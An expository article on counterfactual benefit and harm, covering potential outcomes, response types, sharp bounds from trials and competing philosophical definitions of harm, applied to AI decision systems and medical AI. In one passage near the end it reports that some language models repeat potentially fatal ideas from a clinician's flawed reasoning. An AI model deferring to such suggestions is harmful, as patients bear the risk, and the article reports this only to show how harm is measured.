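# Measuring Whether AI Decisions Help or Harm Individuals: Counterfactual Benefit and Harm

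## Individual benefit and harm, and why averages hide them

Counterfactual benefit and harm measure how a decision affects individual people. They compare a person's outcome under the decision with the outcome the same person would have had under an alternative. The person benefits if the decision leaves them better off than the alternative would have, and is harmed if it leaves them worse off. The decision may be a prescription, a judge's order to detain a defendant, a change to a website, or a machine-learning model's selection of patients for a scan. The measures come from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of actions, and researchers began applying them to algorithms in earnest around 2022.

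Most evaluations measure only the average effect. An evaluator runs a trial, compares the mean outcome with and without the new system, and recommends the system if the mean goes up. A higher mean shows that total gains exceed total losses, but not how many people lost. A system that helps a few people and harms nobody can have the same average effect as one that helps many and harms nearly as many.

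### Two potential outcomes, one of them visible

We compare two actions for one person. The treatment is the action we are evaluating, such as a drug, an automated decision or showing AI advice to a doctor, and the other action is the alternative. The person has two potential outcomes, $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$, which are the outcomes they would have under the treatment and the alternative, respectively. In the simplest case, an outcome is either good (1) or bad (0). The effect of the treatment on this person is $Y(1) - Y(0)$.

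Nobody can compute that difference from observation, because only the potential outcome for the action the person gets ever happens. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Holland's example is a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic program. The school can have the child's test score after that year or after a year of the standard program, but not both.

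Trying both actions in turn on the same person shows both outcomes only if we assume that the person would respond the same way at both times and that the first action does not affect the response to the second. Holland gives the example of a light switch, where flicking it on and then off seems to show both outcomes. The assumptions are reasonable for a lamp, but they are much harder to accept for a child who has already learned the arithmetic, and they cannot hold for a patient who has died.

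The notation also assumes that there is only one version of the treatment and that one person's treatment does not change another person's outcome (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2023, *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*). A model that ranks applicants for a single job violates the second assumption, known as no interference, because moving one applicant up moves someone else down.

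Holland's "statistical solution" is to estimate an average effect instead of an individual one. The outcomes of people who get the treatment give an estimate of the mean of $Y(1)$, and the outcomes of people who get the alternative give an estimate of the mean of $Y(0)$. The difference between the two means is the average effect. This works very well for estimating averages, but it never pairs one person's two outcomes, and that pair determines whether the treatment helps or harms them.

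### The four response types

With two actions and a good-or-bad outcome, each person has one of four possible pairs of potential outcomes, called their response type. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins described the four types in 1986, according to *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*. Their labels are rather grim because they had harmful exposures and disease in mind. Ben-Michael and colleagues label the same types from the point of view of someone deciding whether to treat.

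| Response type | Outcome under treatment | Outcome under alternative | Label in epidemiology | Label for the treatment | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | good | bad | preventive | useful | $P(B)$ |
| Harmed | bad | good | causative | harmful | $P(H)$ |
| Good outcome either way | good | good | immune | harmless | $g$ |
| Bad outcome either way | bad | bad | doomed | useless | $d$ |

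The probability of benefit, $P(B)$, is the share of people in the top row, and the probability of harm, $P(H)$, is the share in the row below it:

$$P(B) = P\big(Y(1)=1,\ Y(0)=0\big), \qquad P(H) = P\big(Y(1)=0,\ Y(0)=1\big).$$

Some papers call $P(H)$ the fraction negatively affected, or the treatment harm rate.

The link to the average effect takes two lines. If everyone got the treatment, the people with a good outcome would be those it helps plus those who do well either way, a share of $P(B) + g$. If everyone got the alternative, the people with a good outcome would be those the treatment would have harmed plus, again, those who do well either way, a share of $P(H) + g$. Subtract, and $g$ cancels:

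$$\text{average effect} = \big(P(B) + g\big) - \big(P(H) + g\big) = P(B) - P(H).$$

If a trial shows an average effect of 30 percentage points, $P(B)$ exceeds $P(H)$ by 30 points, but the two could be 30% and 0%, or 40% and 10%. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives an example with these numbers. A disease kills half of the people who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. A second treatment also has an 80% survival rate, but it cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20%. The first treatment kills no one who would have lived, so $P(H)$ is 0% and $P(B)$ is 30%. Half of the patients killed by the second would have recovered untreated, so $P(H)$ is 10% and $P(B)$ is 40%. Richens and colleagues write that doctors systematically favor the first treatment. An algorithm that maximizes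 the survival rate would score the two equally.

A similar identity holds when outcomes come in degrees, but with amounts of benefit and harm in place of numbers of people. Richens and colleagues prove that the difference in expected utility between an action and the alternative equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. A positive average no longer guarantees that the treatment helps more people than it harms, as it does with good-or-bad outcomes, because a large gain for a few can outweigh small losses for most.

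### An average effect of zero

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives a clear example using an A/B test, in which an online platform randomly shows each user either the existing version of a page (A) or a new one (B). Suppose half the users in each group click. The average effect is zero, and a product manager would normally conclude that the change is harmless.

Here are three user populations that would all produce this result. In the middle one, which is also from Kallus, each user's two potential outcomes behave like two independent tosses of a fair coin.

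| | Change affects no one | Independent coin tosses | Change affects everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped (click only under B) | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Harmed (click only under A) | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Click either way | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Click under neither | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| **Click rate in arm A** | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **Click rate in arm B** | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Every possibility in between also fits the data. A bigger test would not narrow the range, because even with a hundred million users, each arm would still click half the time.

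*Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) gives a higher-stakes version of the click example. In a drug trial, 10% of patients die with the drug and 10% die with a placebo. The drug may have no effect on anyone's survival, or it may save 10% of the population and kill another 10%, or its effect may lie somewhere in between. Suppose it also relieves pain for a while. If it has no effect on survival, anyone might as well take it. If it saves some people and kills others, people in mild pain have a reason to avoid it, but Mueller and Pearl think some people in unbearable pain would accept the risk.

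A patient who knows nothing special about herself might see no reason to care which account of the drug is true, because on both she has a 90% chance of survival with or without it. Mueller and Pearl concede that she cannot know whether she is among the people the drug would save or among those it would kill. Statisticians disagree about whether $P(H)$ should influence her choice at all, but the arithmetic above holds either way.

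### Seeing, doing and imagining

A trial is the best evidence there usually is, so its silence on $P(H)$ needs explaining. It helps to separate three kinds of question, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged as a "ladder of causation". Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give an example of each:

- Seeing: what does a symptom tell us about the disease?
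- Doing: if I take aspirin, will my headache go away?
- Imagining: was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?

Records of past cases are enough to answer questions about seeing. Questions about doing require an experiment, or assumptions that replace one. The question about imagining asks what would have happened without the aspirin to a person who took it and now feels better. Questions about harm are of this third kind, because saying that a decision harmed someone means that they would have done better under a different decision.

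Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one level almost always leave questions at the higher levels open. In a trial, for example, random assignment gives both arms the same mix of the four response types, apart from chance differences. The success rate in the treated arm therefore estimates $P(B) + g$, and the success rate in the other arm estimates $P(H) + g$. Since the four shares also add up to one, there are three equations for four unknowns. Moving one percent of the population out of each of the "helped" and "harmed" rows, and one percent into each of the two "either way" rows, would not change the expected success rate in either arm.

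*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) illustrates this gap with invented data about Mr. B, who has survived a disease without taking a certain drug for it and is now thinking of starting. In a randomized study, 1.6% of the people on the drug died. In a survey of patients who made their own choice, 0.2% of the users died. Neither figure is Mr. B's risk, because he is known to have chosen not to take the drug and to have survived without it, and neither study shows what the drug does to people like that. From the two datasets together, Tian and Pearl can only place his risk between 0.2% and 3.1%. They add that a new trial on a sample of non-users would measure it. This is possible because Mr. B can still take the drug, but no new trial can be run on a patient who has already died.

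### What data can and cannot pin down

Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine a single value for it. Identification is separate from sampling error. A trial identifies the average effect, even though a small trial estimates it only roughly, because a large enough trial would estimate it precisely. The A/B test does not identify $P(H)$, because no sample size would narrow it to one value.

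The A/B test still limits $P(H)$ to at most 50%, because only the half of users who click under A can lose a click. The sharp bounds, meaning the narrowest interval that the data and assumptions allow, are 0 and 50%. Unlike a confidence interval, sharp bounds do not shrink as the sample grows. Tightening them requires a different kind of data or a further assumption.

This field relies most on the assumption of unconfoundedness. It holds when, among people with the same recorded characteristics, who received the treatment is unrelated to their potential outcomes. A randomized trial ensures this by design, but the assumption may fail in records of ordinary practice. For example, if a drug relieves symptoms, terminal patients may be more eager to take it, and its users will then die more often for reasons unrelated to the drug. If unconfoundedness holds, and every kind of person had some chance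 of being treated and some chance of not being treated, researchers can identify the average effect from ordinary records just as they can from a trial.

But it usually does not make $P(H)$ identifiable. Kallus shows that trial data, or unconfounded records, identify the harm from switching everyone to the treatment if and only if, in practically every group of people with the same recorded characteristics, all members have the same outcome under at least one of the two actions. Few real groups are so uniform. One example would be a group in which every untreated patient dies. The treatment cannot harm anyone in that group, and the treated patients who survive are exactly the people it helped.

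### Why subgroup averages do not solve the problem

Analysts usually respond to worries about averages by computing the average effect separately for men and women, or for every combination of age, diagnosis and test results, and they call the result personalized. Mueller and Pearl point out that it is still an average over the people who share those characteristics.

An example from Mueller and Pearl shows how little an average effect can reveal. In an invented trial of a drug for a deadly disease, about 49% of patients survive with the drug and 21% without it, and the figures are the same for men and women. The average effect is therefore 28 points in each subgroup. This result is equally consistent with a drug that saves 28% of patients and harms none, and with one that saves 49% and kills 21%. Mueller and Pearl constructed the example so that the drug harms no women but kills 21% of men,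 a difference that only data from outside the trial reveal.

If a subgroup's average effect is negative, $P(H)$ exceeds $P(B)$ there, so the treatment must harm somebody in that subgroup. A positive or zero average does not rule out harm. Neither does giving each subgroup the action with the better average for it, which is the policy that much of the work on algorithmic decision rules aims for. Kallus shows that the data can never rule out that this policy gives everybody the action that is better for them, and can hardly ever confirm it. More detailed characteristics narrow the range of possible values for $P(B)$ and $P(H)$, but these remain shares of a group, however small, and do not identify which type a given member is.

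### Where the measures come from

The idea began with assigning blame for past events. Epidemiologists and courts wanted to know how likely it was that someone who fell ill after exposure to a hazard would have stayed well without the exposure. The journal version of Tian and Pearl credits a counterfactual definition of this probability to Robins and Greenland (1989). Pearl's *Probabilities of causation* (1999) compared it with the legal standard of "more probable than not" and distinguished causes that are necessary for an outcome, sufficient for it, or both. The following year Tian and Pearl derived sharp bounds for all of these quantities. One of them, the probability that a cause is both necessary and sufficient, is $P(B)$ when the outcome is a good one such as recovery. Researchers gradually applied these ideas to algorithms. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*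 (2020) used potential outcomes to study what happens when judges receive a computed risk assessment before deciding on pretrial detention. In 2022 Kallus bounded the harm from changes to online platforms and social programs, and Richens and colleagues proposed that automated agents should weigh harm more heavily than benefit. Ben-Michael and colleagues developed methods for learning treatment rules that do the same. More recently, Watson and Beckers's *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) dropped the assumption that each person has a fixed response type and let chance affect the outcome even when everything about the person is settled.

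## Fixing the comparison: which decision, against what, and harm in which sense

Judging whether an AI system harms patients requires saying what would happen to them without it. Before any data come in, the evaluator has to choose which two actions $P(B)$ and $P(H)$ will compare and define harm. Different choices can reverse the verdict even when the facts stay the same.

### Which decision against which

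A hospital that buys a diagnostic model could compare doctors who see its advice with doctors who do not. It could also compare the model deciding alone with a doctor deciding alone, or a new rule for who gets a scan with the current rule. A model can do well in one of these comparisons and badly in another.

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) report a randomized study that shows how much the measured effect of AI depends on the comparison. They asked 101 US generalist physicians to write management plans for cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Each physician did two cases without AI tools, two with access to the chatbot GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they liked. Physicians' plans scored higher with access to AI than without it. But physicians with AI still scored lower than many AI systems did alone, and they often left out good recommendations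 that the chatbot had made. Some physicians never used the AI they had access to, and the gap between users and non-users was larger than the gap between the arms. The comparison of users and non-users is weaker evidence because the physicians chose whether to use AI.

When the treatment consists of showing a doctor the AI's advice, the potential outcomes are still the patient's, but they depend on how the doctor reacts. Bad advice harms nobody if the doctor ignores it, and good advice can harm the patient if the doctor misreads it.

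For a change of rules, Kallus gives a general formula. A policy $\pi$ takes a person's recorded characteristics $X$ and returns an action, 1 for the treatment or 0 for the alternative. The harm from replacing policy $\pi_0$ with policy $\pi_1$ is the share of people who would have a good outcome under the old policy and a bad one under the new:

$$P(H)_{\pi_0 \to \pi_1} = P\big(Y(\pi_0(X)) = 1,\ Y(\pi_1(X)) = 0\big).$$

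People who get the same action under both policies don't affect the comparison. Others are worse off if the new policy starts treating them and their response type is "harmed", or if it stops treating them and their type is "helped". An evaluation that measures only side effects among the newly treated will miss the second group.

Suppose a hospital replaces an age cutoff for scans with a model's recommendations, and the two agree on 92% of patients. The switch can harm at most 8% of all patients, but it could harm a large share of those whose care changes. An evaluator should therefore say whether a harm rate refers to all patients or only to those whose care changes.

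If $\pi_0$ treats nobody and $\pi_1$ treats everybody, the formula gives the ordinary $P(H)$. If $\pi_0$ treats nobody and $\pi_1$ is a targeted policy, it gives the harm from introducing that policy. Kallus also sets $\pi_0$ to a policy that nobody would deploy, the exact opposite of $\pi_1$. The formula then gives the share of people to whom $\pi_1$ gives the worse of their two actions, which is the policy's error rate for individuals.

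### Harm against a default action

Many philosophers hold that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. They call this the counterfactual comparative account of harm. "Without it" is vague, because a doctor who does not prescribe one drug may prescribe another or send the patient home. Richens and colleagues make the account precise by comparing the action with a specified default action, $\bar a$. For a new drug the default might be a placebo, and for an accusation of negligence it might be standard care.

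Their definition uses a utility function $U$, which scores how good a result is for the person. Suppose an agent took action $a$ in circumstances $x$ and the outcome was $y$. The harm is

$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P\big(Y(\bar a) = y^* \mid a, x, y\big)\, \max\{0,\ U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}.$$

To compute the harm, $h$, we ask what would have happened to the same person under the default action, given everything we know about what did happen. There may be several possible outcomes $y^*$, each with a probability. For each one, we take the amount by which its utility exceeds that of the actual outcome, or zero if it doesn't. The harm is the probability-weighted average of these amounts. The benefit, $b$, is the same average with the two utilities swapped. To get the expected harm of an action before taking it, we average $h$ over the outcomes the action might have.

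Expected utility splits into benefit and harm because of a simple fact about subtraction. If a person gets utility $u$ and would have had $u^*$ under the default, then

$$\max\{0, u-u^*\} - \max\{0, u^*-u\} = u - u^*.$$

At most one of the two terms on the left is above zero. Averaging over everybody gives

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \bar a] = \mathbb{E}[b] - \mathbb{E}[h].$$

An action can increase benefit and harm by the same amount without changing expected utility. If we score good outcomes 1 and bad outcomes 0, the expected harm is $P(H)$.

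### Two treatments, three defaults

Richens and colleagues' two treatments have equal survival rates but do different amounts of harm. To compute the harm, they build a causal model, which is a set of equations that fix each patient's outcome under every action. Their model gives patients three independent traits:

- Half of patients are robust and survive without treatment.
- 40% are resistant to treatment 1, which does nothing for them.
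- 20% are allergic to treatment 2, which kills them.

Treatment 1 saves everyone who is robust or not resistant, and treatment 2 saves everyone who is not allergic. Multiplying the probabilities gives the proportions of six kinds of patient.

| Share of patients | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | lives | lives | lives |
| 10% | lives | lives | dies |
| 24% | dies | lives | lives |
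| 6% | dies | lives | dies |
| 16% | dies | dies | lives |
| 4% | dies | dies | dies |
| **Survival** | **50%** | **80%** | **80%** |

The 10% of patients in the second row are the ones treatment 2 harms compared with no treatment. The same six rows also give the harm and benefit measured against the other two possible defaults.

| Action | Against no treatment | Against treatment 1 | Against treatment 2 |
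|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | none | harm 30%, benefit 0% | harm 40%, benefit 10% |
| Treatment 1 | harm 0%, benefit 30% | none | harm 16%, benefit 16% |
| Treatment 2 | harm 10%, benefit 40% | harm 16%, benefit 16% | none |

Treatment 1 harms no one if the default is no treatment, but it harms 16% of patients if treatment 2 is already standard care. Withholding treatment harms no one if no treatment is the default, and harms 30% or 40% of patients if the default is one of the two treatments, depending on which. In every comparison, benefit minus harm equals the difference in survival rates.

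Most of these figures also depend on the three traits being independent. If every allergic patient were also robust, treatment 2 would harm 20% of patients compared with no treatment. If none were, it would harm nobody, although survival would be 80% in both cases.

Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default and leave it to the practitioner, just as an experimenter has to choose a control group. They argue that ordinary questions about harm usually imply a default. If a patient gets treatment 1 and dies, and someone asks whether the drug harmed her, the implied default is no treatment and the answer is no. If guidelines call for treatment 1 and the doctor does nothing, the implied default is treatment 1. Of every 100 untreated patients, 50 die, and treatment 1 would have saved 30 of those 50, so the expected harm to a patient who dies is 0.6. A bystander who does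 nothing causes no harm, because the default for a bystander is to do nothing, though Richens and colleagues add that failing to help may still be morally wrong.

But the default is not always what the rules require. In another case from Richens and colleagues, a doctor follows the guidelines and gives treatment 2, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction. If the default were the guideline treatment, the harm would be zero, because the doctor's action would be compared with itself. Richens and colleagues think that someone who asks about harm here wants to know what the drug did, so they compare it with no treatment.

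*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies the same definition to an AI system's beliefs about its own choices. The probabilities then come from the system's internal model of the world, which may be wrong. The paper uses the system's behavior to derive bounds on how much harm the system expects from a decision, relative to a baseline decision.

Comparing harm in pairs can give circular rankings when there are more than two options. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, give an example with three tuberculosis treatments in which B is less harmful than A, C is less harmful than B, but C is more harmful than A. They conclude that harm should be based on expected utility instead, which is the interventionist view.

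A circle of this kind is easy to build by counting people. One example has three equal groups, with outcomes graded from 1 (worst) to 3 (best).

| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Group 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Group 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A switch from A to B makes one third of people worse off and two thirds better off, and so does a switch from B to C. But a switch from A to C makes two thirds worse off, so these pairwise comparisons form a cycle. Measuring every option against one fixed default avoids the cycle because each option then gets a single number. The ranking still depends on the default.

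### Objections to the simple comparison

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, argue that comparing one action with one default gives wrong answers in some cases. In one example, a military drone has to decide whether to bomb one of two nearby camps. One holds refugees, and the other holds rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone bombs the refugee camp by mistake. The refugees would have died anyway, so by the simple comparison the drone did no harm, yet most people would say it harmed them.

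In other cases, whether a decision harmed someone depends on the choice of default. A self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead and will hit it in 8 seconds. It has to give its driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, so it steers into the safety fence instead and injures him. Bob says he could have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. Steering into the fence benefited Bob compared with a collision, which would have injured him much more severely, but it may have harmed him compared with an alert.

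Beckers and colleagues also describe a hospital system that reads brain scans more accurately than humans do overall but misses one patient's operable tumor, and the patient dies. The family compares this with a human reading, which would probably have caught the tumor. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, and that the only fair comparison is with outcomes that could have occurred under that policy. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the default, and they consider it an advantage of their account that it makes the disagreement explicit.

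Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default utility, $d$, which is the level of well-being the person could reasonably expect. They also use a broader test of causation. Under the usual "but-for" test, an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Their test lets us keep some other facts as they actually were when we imagine that the action did not happen. In the drone case, we can hold fixed that the rebels did not kill the refugees. Without the bomb, the refugees then survive, so the bomb caused their deaths.

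An action harms a person, on this account, if it leaves them below the default utility and if it, rather than some alternative action, caused that outcome rather than a better one. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, a paper they have since expanded, turn this into an amount. If the actual outcome is $o$ and the alternative would have led to $o'$, the harm is

$$\max\{0,\ \min(d,\ U(o')) - U(o)\},$$

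and they take the largest value over all the alternatives. The $\min$ means that nobody can complain about missing something impossible, or something beyond what they could expect. Their example is a waiter who expects a 20% tip on a \$100 bill. A customer with only \$5 in her wallet does not harm the waiter by leaving \$5, but she does by leaving \$1. A customer with \$30 does no harm by leaving \$20.

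In the 2026 version of the paper, Beckers and colleagues object to three parts of Richens and colleagues' analysis of the two drugs. These are using the but-for test, comparing each drug with no treatment instead of considering all three options together, and making no treatment the default. Because such effective drugs exist, Beckers and colleagues set the default utility to that of being cured, and find that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%.

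The table of six kinds of patient shows where these numbers come from. Under each treatment, 20% of patients die, made up of 16% who would have lived under some other option and 4% who would have died under every option. On Beckers and colleagues' account, the whole difference between the two drugs comes from that 4%. They count those deaths against treatment 2, because the drug killed the patients before the disease could, but not against treatment 1, which only failed to help them.

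They object to the default because a doctor who treats nobody would then harm nobody, so no treatment would be preferable to treatment 2, which saves far more lives. This would be a serious problem if the doctor tried only to minimize harm, but Richens and colleagues weigh harm against benefit. Treatment 2 has a benefit of 40% and a harm of 10%, so their rule would reject it only if harm had more than four times the weight of benefit.

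The choice of default utility can change a decision just as easily as the choice of default action. Beckers and colleagues compare a medication that keeps a patient stable (utility 0.5) with surgery that either cures the patient (utility 1) or kills them (utility 0). Suppose the surgery is fatal 5% of the time. If the patient expects full health, the default is 1, so the medication causes a harm of 0.5 and the surgery an expected harm of 0.05. The surgery is less harmful. If the patient has grown used to the medication over years, the default drops to 0.5. The medication then causes no harm and the surgery an expected harm of 0.025, so the medication is less harmful.

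Beckers and colleagues also allow different defaults for harm and benefit. If guests at a child's birthday party usually bring a gift worth \$15 to \$20, a cheaper gift is a harm, a more expensive one is a benefit, and anything in between is neither. For adding up harm across people, they suggest penalizing policies that concentrate it on an identifiable group. These additions match some common intuitions, but Richens and colleagues point out that expected utility no longer splits neatly into benefit minus harm under Beckers and colleagues' definition.

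Richens and colleagues offer counterexamples of their own. A soldier is drowning, and his officer decides not to swim out. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The soldier dies either way. But if we hold fixed that the first sniper did not fire, a rescue would have worked, so under the broader test the officer harmed him. In another case, a thief takes money from Bob and a kind colleague pays him back in full. Bob ends up no poorer than he expected to be, so with the obvious default utility the theft does not count as harming him.

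Neither side has a definition that gets every case right. Most of the disputed cases involve a second cause waiting to act, such as the rebels or the other sniper, and to judge them we need to know in detail what would have happened under each cause. A trial records only the action and the outcome, so Kallus and others who estimate harm from data use the simple comparison with one alternative.

### Total harm and harm along one path

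A treatment can affect a person in more than one way. Chemotherapy attacks a tumor and also poisons the patient, and a doctor may want to know which of the two does the damage. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, split harm accordingly. They call the step in between, such as toxicity, a mediator, $M$. It would take the value $M(1)$ under the treatment and $M(0)$ under the alternative. $Y(1, M(0))$ is then the outcome of a patient who gets the drug but whose toxicity stays at the level it would have had without it. Harm is the share of people who lose at a given step:

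$$\begin{aligned}
\text{direct harm} &= P\big(Y(1,M(0)) < Y(0,M(0))\big)\\
\text{indirect harm} &= P\big(Y(1,M(1)) < Y(1,M(0))\big)\\
\text{total harm} &= P\big(Y(1,M(1)) < Y(0,M(0))\big)
\end{aligned}$$

Direct harm comes from the drug with toxicity held fixed, and indirect harm comes from the change in toxicity. Total harm is the ordinary $P(H)$. Yan and colleagues use two equal groups to show that direct and indirect harm need not add up to total harm.

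| | Without the drug | Drug, toxicity held still | Drug, toxicity changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | good | bad | good |
| Group 2 | bad | good | bad |

The drug's direct effect harms group 1 and helps group 2, and in both groups the change in toxicity cancels that effect. Everyone ends up where they would have been without the drug, so the total harm is zero, but direct and indirect harm are each 50%. Averages would not reveal these harms either, because along each path the losses in one group cancel the gains in the other.

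The distinction between direct and indirect harm matters if someone can change one path without the other. A version of the drug that did not affect toxicity would help everybody in group 2 and harm everybody in group 1. But direct and indirect harm are harder to measure than total harm. No patient takes the drug while having the toxicity they would have had without it, so nobody can observe $Y(1,M(0))$ directly in either arm of a trial. Estimating even its average requires further assumptions about what else affects toxicity and health.

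Sometimes the choice between total harm and harm along one path is a moral one. Richens and colleagues compare two stories that have the same causal model. In one, Alice steals \$1 from Bob, which stops another thief from taking \$2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death. Bob is better off overall in both stories, but Alice's act is bad for him if we ignore what it prevented. Most people would say that Alice harmed Bob by stealing from him but not by shooting him. Richens and colleagues use harm along the direct path for the theft and total harm for the shooting. We can't choose between these measures from the causal model alone, since it is the same in both stories.

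### Harm as rated by experts

Many studies of medical AI use "harm" in a different sense, where experts read what a model recommends and judge how dangerous it would be. For their benchmark, Wu and colleagues had three physicians rate each of 4,249 possible actions across 100 cases on a scale from 1 to 9. A model makes an error of commission if it recommends an action rated 3 or lower, and an error of omission if it leaves out one rated 7 or higher. An error counts as severe only if all three raters gave the action the most extreme score. Depending on the model, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases had a potentially severe error.

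These ratings are useful for finding dangerous advice before it reaches anyone. But they don't estimate $P(H)$, because they don't measure patient outcomes or account for what the patient's doctor would have done without the AI. For example, failing to suggest an urgent test is a severe error, but it doesn't harm the patient if the doctor was going to order the test anyway.

Wu and colleagues compare the models with an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing. This adviser makes potentially severe errors in 37% of cases, more than any model they tested. The comparison puts the models' error rates in perspective, but it uses overall rates, so it does not show which patients would do worse with a model's advice than with none. It also fits poorly with the finding that omissions make up more than 80% of the models' severe errors. A patient who misses a test because the AI did not suggest it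 is no worse off than with an adviser who suggests nothing. If doing nothing is the default, most of the severe errors are failures to benefit, and they count as harms only when compared with a higher standard, such as a specialist's care.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, also use expert ratings. They gave models 61 published cases along with an imaginary inexperienced doctor's reasoning, which included bad ideas about what to do next. Experts had graded these ideas by how much harm they could do, from mild harm to death. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal ones, and Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting repeated 11%. Repeating a potentially fatal idea is clearly a fault in a medical adviser, but whether it harms a patient depends on whether the doctor would have dropped the idea if the model had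 left it out or advised against it.

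## Bounding benefit and harm from a randomised trial

A randomised trial gives the share of people with a good outcome under the treatment, $p$, and the share under the alternative, $q$. These two rates do not determine $P(B)$ or $P(H)$, but they rule out many values of each.

### From a two-by-two table to the bounds

The four response types fit into a table with one row for each outcome under the treatment and one column for each outcome under the alternative. As before, $g$ is the share of people who do well either way, and $d$ is the share who do badly either way.

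| | Good under alternative | Bad under alternative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good under treatment** | $g$ | $P(B)$ | $p$ |
| **Bad under treatment** | $P(H)$ | $d$ | $1-p$ |
| **Total** | $q$ | $1-q$ | $1$ |

The treated arm supplies the row totals and the other arm supplies the column totals. The trial leaves the four inner cells open, but once we pick a value for $P(H)$, the totals determine the other three:

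$$g = q - P(H), \qquad d = 1 - p - P(H), \qquad P(B) = p - q + P(H).$$

No cell can be negative. For $g$ this means that $P(H)$ is at most $q$, for $d$ that it is at most $1-p$, and for $P(B)$ that it is at least $q-p$. Together with $P(H) \ge 0$, this gives

$$\max\{0,\ q-p\} \ \le\ P(H) \ \le\ \min\{q,\ 1-p\}.$$

Adding $p-q$ to every part gives the limits for benefit:

$$\max\{0,\ p-q\} \ \le\ P(B) \ \le\ \min\{p,\ 1-q\}.$$

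These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. They are sharp, because every value of $P(H)$ within the limits gives each cell of the table a share between 0 and 1, and a population with those shares would produce the same trial results. Everyone the treatment harms would have done well without it and does badly with it, so $P(H)$ can't exceed the share of people who would do well without treatment or the share who would do badly with it.

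### The trial with 49% and 21% survival

In Mueller and Pearl's invented drug trial, 490 of 1,000 men survive with the drug and 210 of 1,000 survive without it. Papers on both sides of the debate about counterfactual harm use these numbers. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) opposes basing treatment decisions on $P(B)$ and $P(H)$, but derives the same bounds from the trial as the other papers.

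With $p = 0.49$ and $q = 0.21$, $P(H)$ lies between 0 and 0.21, and $P(B)$ lies between 0.28 and 0.49. Here is the table filled in at both extremes and at a point in between where surviving with the drug is unrelated to surviving without it.

| | Least harm | Unrelated outcomes | Most harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped, $P(B)$ | 28% | 38.7% | 49% |
| Harmed, $P(H)$ | 0% | 10.7% | 21% |
| Survive either way | 21% | 10.3% | 0% |
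| Die either way | 51% | 40.3% | 30% |
| **Survive with the drug** | 49% | 49% | 49% |
| **Survive without the drug** | 21% | 21% | 21% |

All three columns fit the trial.

The sum of $P(B)$ and $P(H)$ is the share of men whose survival depends on the choice of treatment. Dawid and Senn treat this sum as the one free quantity in the table, and here it can range from 28% to 70%.

The bounds also affect a statistic doctors often use, the "number needed to treat" to prevent one more death. Trialists usually compute it as one divided by the average effect, which gives about 3.6 patients here. Mueller and Pearl argue that the divisor should be $P(B)$, because "prevent" refers to people whom the drug saves. The number then lies between 2.0 and the usual 3.6.

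The bounds do not depend on each man having a fixed response type. Watson and Beckers prove that they stay the same if chance partly determines who survives, as long as we make no further assumptions about how it does so.

### A bigger trial does not narrow the interval

The bounds are estimates. With 1,000 men in each arm, the 21% survival rate has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the true upper bound on $P(H)$ could easily be 19% or 23%. With 100,000 men in each arm, the margin falls to a quarter of a point, but $P(H)$ can still be anywhere from zero to the upper bound.

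The intervals for benefit and harm have the same width, which is the smallest of the four rates $p$, $1-p$, $q$ and $1-q$. The width is 21 percentage points in the drug trial and 50 in Kallus's A/B test, the maximum possible. The bounds meet only if one of the four rates is zero, which Dawid and Senn call "a most unusual state of affairs".

Rare outcomes give narrow bounds, but these can still leave it unclear how much harm a treatment does relative to its benefit. Suppose 2% of patients die without a drug and 1% die with it. $P(H)$ is then at most 1%, which is as large as the average effect. The drug may kill nobody, or it may kill one patient for every two it saves.

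When the average effect is zero or positive, the lower bound on $P(H)$ is zero, so a trial with a binary outcome can only give an upper bound on the probability of harm.

### Outcomes that come in degrees

If the outcome is a disability score or months of survival, and higher is better, $P(H)$ is the share of people whose outcome would be lower with the treatment than without it, $P(Y(1) < Y(0))$. The trial provides the distribution of outcomes in each arm, and comparing the two distributions at different cutoffs gives the bounds.

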